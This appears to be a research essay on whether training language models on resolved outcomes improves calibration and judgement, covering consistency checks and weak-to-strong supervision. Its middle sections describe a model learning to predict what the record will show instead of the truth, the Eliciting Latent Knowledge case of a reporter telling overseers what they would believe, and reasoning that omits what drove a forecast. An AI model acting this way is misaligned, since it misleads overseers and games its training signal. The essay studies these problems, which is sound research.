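Many judgements have no later outcome to train on. A court never learns whether a detained defendant would have missed trial, and no event will show whether a research plan was the best one available or whether an argument in moral philosophy is sound. Other questions resolve, but decades too late to use in training. Training on the outcomes that are available could still help with these judgements if the model learned something general, such as how reliable its own answers are.

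### Calibration outside forecasting

After training OpenForecaster 8B on news events, Chandak and colleagues tested it on three benchmarks that don't involve forecasting, without giving it any articles. SimpleQA has questions about obscure facts, MMLU-Pro has exam questions from many subjects, and GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions. They found that the model was better calibrated on all three than before training. The paper shows the size of each improvement only in a chart, and *Curating the Future*, a later version of the work, repeats the claim without giving figures.

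As with the forecasts, better calibration may only mean that the model has become less confident in general, not that it can tell which of its answers are right. Training on the news questions could easily have this effect, because Qwen3-8B got only about a fifth of the validation questions right. A benchmark on which the model is too cautious before training would be a harder test, since lowering its confidence in general would make its calibration worse.

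Chandak and colleagues propose replacing any answer whose confidence is below 0.1 with "I do not know". For this use, it matters whether the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Two invented models each answer 10 of 100 questions correctly, and both are perfectly calibrated.

| Stated confidence | Questions it answers under the rule | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
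| 0.10 on all 100 questions | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.05 on 80 questions, 0.30 on 20 | 20 | 6 | 14 |

The rule helps only a model that can distinguish its better answers from its worse ones. In an earlier version of their paper, Chandak and colleagues reported that the training itself reduced hallucinations (confident false statements) on SimpleQA. In the current version, they claim only that better calibration can be used to reduce them.

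Training on other kinds of checkable question has a similar effect. *CALIBER* (2026) describes a method that uses mathematics problems to train a model to state its confidence both before and after it reasons. After this training, models with 7 and 30 billion parameters were better calibrated on GPQA and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, though their stated confidence still didn't match their accuracy exactly. Mathematics problems involve no future events, so the improvement probably comes from scoring a model's confidence against a known answer, whatever the source of that answer. The result is therefore weaker evidence for outcome labels in particular.

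Calibration doesn't always carry over even from one set of forecasting questions to another. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) tested several standard corrections on 3,208 questions from the prediction market Kalshi that resolved after August 2025, and they increased calibration error. A small language model trained to adjust the forecasts did better on the same questions. This weakens the case for fitted corrections as an easy substitute for training, at least when the questions change.

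### Checking forecasts against one another

A forecast that can't be compared with an outcome can still be compared with the same model's other forecasts. For example, if a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60 per cent chance of winning the 2028 presidential election, we can tell before the election that at least one forecast is too high, because the two chances can't add up to more than 100 per cent.

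Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned ten such rules into scores. Their arbitrage measure is the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's forecasts. A trader who moves the model's price from F to p earns ln(p/F) if the event happens and ln((1 − p)/(1 − F)) if it doesn't. Moving both parties from 0.6 to 0.5 therefore earns

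ln(0.5/0.6) + ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.041,

whichever party wins. The researchers count a check as failed if the profit is 0.01 or more, which is about what a model would lose by giving the two parties 0.5 and 0.6.

Their frequentist measure allows for chance by comparing the model's inconsistency with that expected from a hypothetical forecaster that simulates the future many times and reports how often each event occurs. This forecaster's answers would disagree slightly because each rests on a limited number of simulations.

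A consistent forecaster can still be badly wrong. One that gives the Democrats 0.9 and the Republicans 0.1 passes the check, but if the true probability is 0.5 for each, its expected log score is −1.20 per question. The inconsistent forecaster that gave both parties 0.6 would do better, scoring −0.71. Paleka and colleagues point out that answering 50 per cent to every question passes three of their ten checks, though by the conditions they list, it passes seven.

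| Check | What it requires | Always 0.5 passes? | Correlation with Brier score (questions from forecasting sites; from news) | Change in violations after outcome training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | An event and its opposite sum to 1 | yes | 0.60; −0.36 | +46% |
| Paraphrase | Reworded questions get the same forecast | yes | 0.57; 0.13 | −33% |
| Consequence | If P implies Q, P is no more likely than Q | yes | 0.51; 0.21 | −67% |
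| And | "P and Q" fits the forecasts for P and for Q | yes | 0.68; 0.54 | −75% |
| Conditional | P times "Q if P" equals "P and Q" | no | 0.92; 0.71 | −15% |
| Double conditional | The same rule for three events | no | 0.78; 0.75 | −3% |

Paleka and colleagues calculated the correlations across a range of forecasters, using the arbitrage measure. A high value means that the forecasters who broke the rule most also had the worst Brier scores. This is partly because better models do most things better. The correlations were 0.62 and 0.49 over all ten checks together, compared with 0.55 and 0.38 for the error rate on MMLU, a general knowledge exam.

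The last column comes from Chandak and colleagues, who ran the checks on OpenForecaster 8B and the untrained Qwen3-8B, using questions about events up to 2028. Overall, violations fell by 15 per cent on the arbitrage measure and 4 per cent on the frequentist one. The paper's main text still gives improvements of 44 and 19 per cent, but the detailed results in the appendix average to the smaller figures, which also appear in the project's online summary, *OpenForecaster*.

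Most of the gain came from rules that a model can satisfy without knowing much. The two conditional checks, which on the arbitrage measure had the closest link to accuracy, improved by only 15 and 3 per cent. The average negation violation rose from 0.043 to 0.063. The starting value was about that of a forecast giving 0.6 to both an event and its opposite. A possible but untested cause of the rise is that training on open-ended questions taught the model to give low probabilities to everything, since giving 0.4 to both breaks the rule as badly as giving 0.6 to both.

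Training a model directly for consistency may not help either. Paleka and colleagues built a system that asks GPT-4o mini several related questions and replaces its forecasts with the nearest consistent ones. The resulting forecasts were more consistent on the rule used to adjust them, but not reliably so on other rules, and their accuracy didn't reliably improve.

The small size of the violations helps to explain this. The trader's profit on a negation check equals the total log score gained by making the two forecasts consistent, so an average violation of 0.043 is worth about 0.02 per question. Outcome training raised the log score of Qwen3-32B on Metaculus questions by 0.15. Paleka and colleagues also warn that a model trained on a consistency score could learn to be consistent without forecasting better. The checks are more useful for finding bad forecasts about distant events than for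 confirming good ones.

### Predicting the record instead of the truth

A more basic objection, which applies even to questions that do resolve, is that the label is whatever the resolver writes down, so the student learns to predict the resolver's record rather than the event itself.

Suppose that 40 per cent of accidents at a country's chemical plants release toxic gas. The companies always deny it, and the news repeats the denial unless an inspector visits, which happens after a quarter of accidents. A resolver who reads the news a month later will record a release after only 10 per cent of accidents. A model that always predicts 0.1 has an expected Brier score of 0.09 on these labels, while a model that predicts the true probability of 0.4 has a worse score of 0.18.

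A more capable student makes the problem worse. If it can predict from the articles which accidents inspectors will visit, it can improve its score to 0.06 by answering 0.4 for those and 0 for the rest. Training then rewards it for ruling out a release where one is least likely to be discovered.

The argument goes back to *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu of the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security cameras will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of a camera, the AI may have information about the theft and still correctly predict that the footage will look normal. The developers therefore train a second component, called the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on cases where people know the answer.

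A reporter that passes on what the AI knows would fit all of those cases, and so would one that works out what a person watching the footage would believe. The two differ only when the footage fools people, and in those cases nobody can supply the correct label. Outcome training has the same problem if the resolver has to rely on the camera.

The usual reply is that the resolver sees more than the supervisor did. A supervisor who reads only the company's statement on the day of the accident might label every case "no release", and the student would learn to answer 0. If a resolver labels the cases a month later using news reports, the student's target rises to 0.10. If lawsuits and leaked documents expose half of the remaining releases within two years, waiting that long raises it to 0.25. The target is still below the true rate of 0.4, but each delay has moved it closer.

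However, waiting for corrected labels makes forecasting questions less useful, since Chandak and colleagues note that a fixed set of questions loses value as base models with later knowledge cutoffs replace older ones. By the time lawsuits correct a label, the next model's pretraining data may include coverage of them. Some records are also never corrected. The gap between the record and what happened is small for an event with many independent witnesses, such as a vote in parliament, and large when one party controls the evidence.

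Turtel and colleagues hide the student's forecasts from the resolver, so the student can't increase its reward by influencing the resolver. This doesn't prevent the resolver from accepting company statements as fact.

A forecasting model's internal activations can contain information that its stated forecasts and reasoning leave out. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* describes probes, small programs that read a model's activations, trained on an 8-billion-parameter forecaster. The probes' probabilities were substantially better calibrated than the model's own. When the researchers removed an influential article from the input, the forecast often changed while the written reasoning stayed the same. The probes predicted the direction of such changes in 84 per cent of cases.

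The study also found that the model's forecast was largely fixed before its reasoning began. These results suggest that the reasoning may omit what influenced the forecast, so readers may not be able to rely on it to judge forecasts on questions with no outcome. Probes could help, but training them also requires questions with known answers.

### Weak supervisors or outcomes

Where no outcome exists, the alternative is a supervisor, who may know less than the student. In the 2023 weak-to-strong experiments of Burns and colleagues, a small model took the supervisor's place after learning from correct labels itself. Their measure compares the student with this supervisor and with a copy of the student trained on correct labels:

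(student − supervisor) / (copy trained on correct labels − supervisor).

If the supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time, the student 75 and the copy 90, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the copy. Students typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks.

Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why the real problem could be harder than their experiment. The large model was pretrained on a great deal of human writing about similar tasks, so it had already received a form of supervision from people more capable than the small model. A future model may also imitate human errors easily because it was trained on so much human writing, whereas GPT-4 had little training in imitating a small model's mistakes.

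Using events after the knowledge cutoff would remove part of the first difficulty, because no pretraining text contains their results. It would also let researchers directly compare outcome labels with a weak supervisor's labels on the same task. None of the studies discussed so far has made that comparison for language models.

Some studies come close, but Kleinberg and colleagues compared outcomes with judges' decisions instead of a weaker model's labels, and Levy used different sets of questions for market prices and outcomes. The correction method in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* learns from both outcomes and human forecasts, so we can't tell from its results how much each contributed.

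The experiment would not be expensive. The 5,120 training questions from *Future-as-Label* are public, and a small model could forecast each of them from the same articles. One copy of a larger model would train on those forecasts and another on the recorded outcomes. The developer would then test both copies on later events and on SimpleQA, whose answers neither had trained on. If the copy trained on outcomes did better only on the later events, there would be little reason to expect outcome labels to improve a model's judgement on questions that never resolve.
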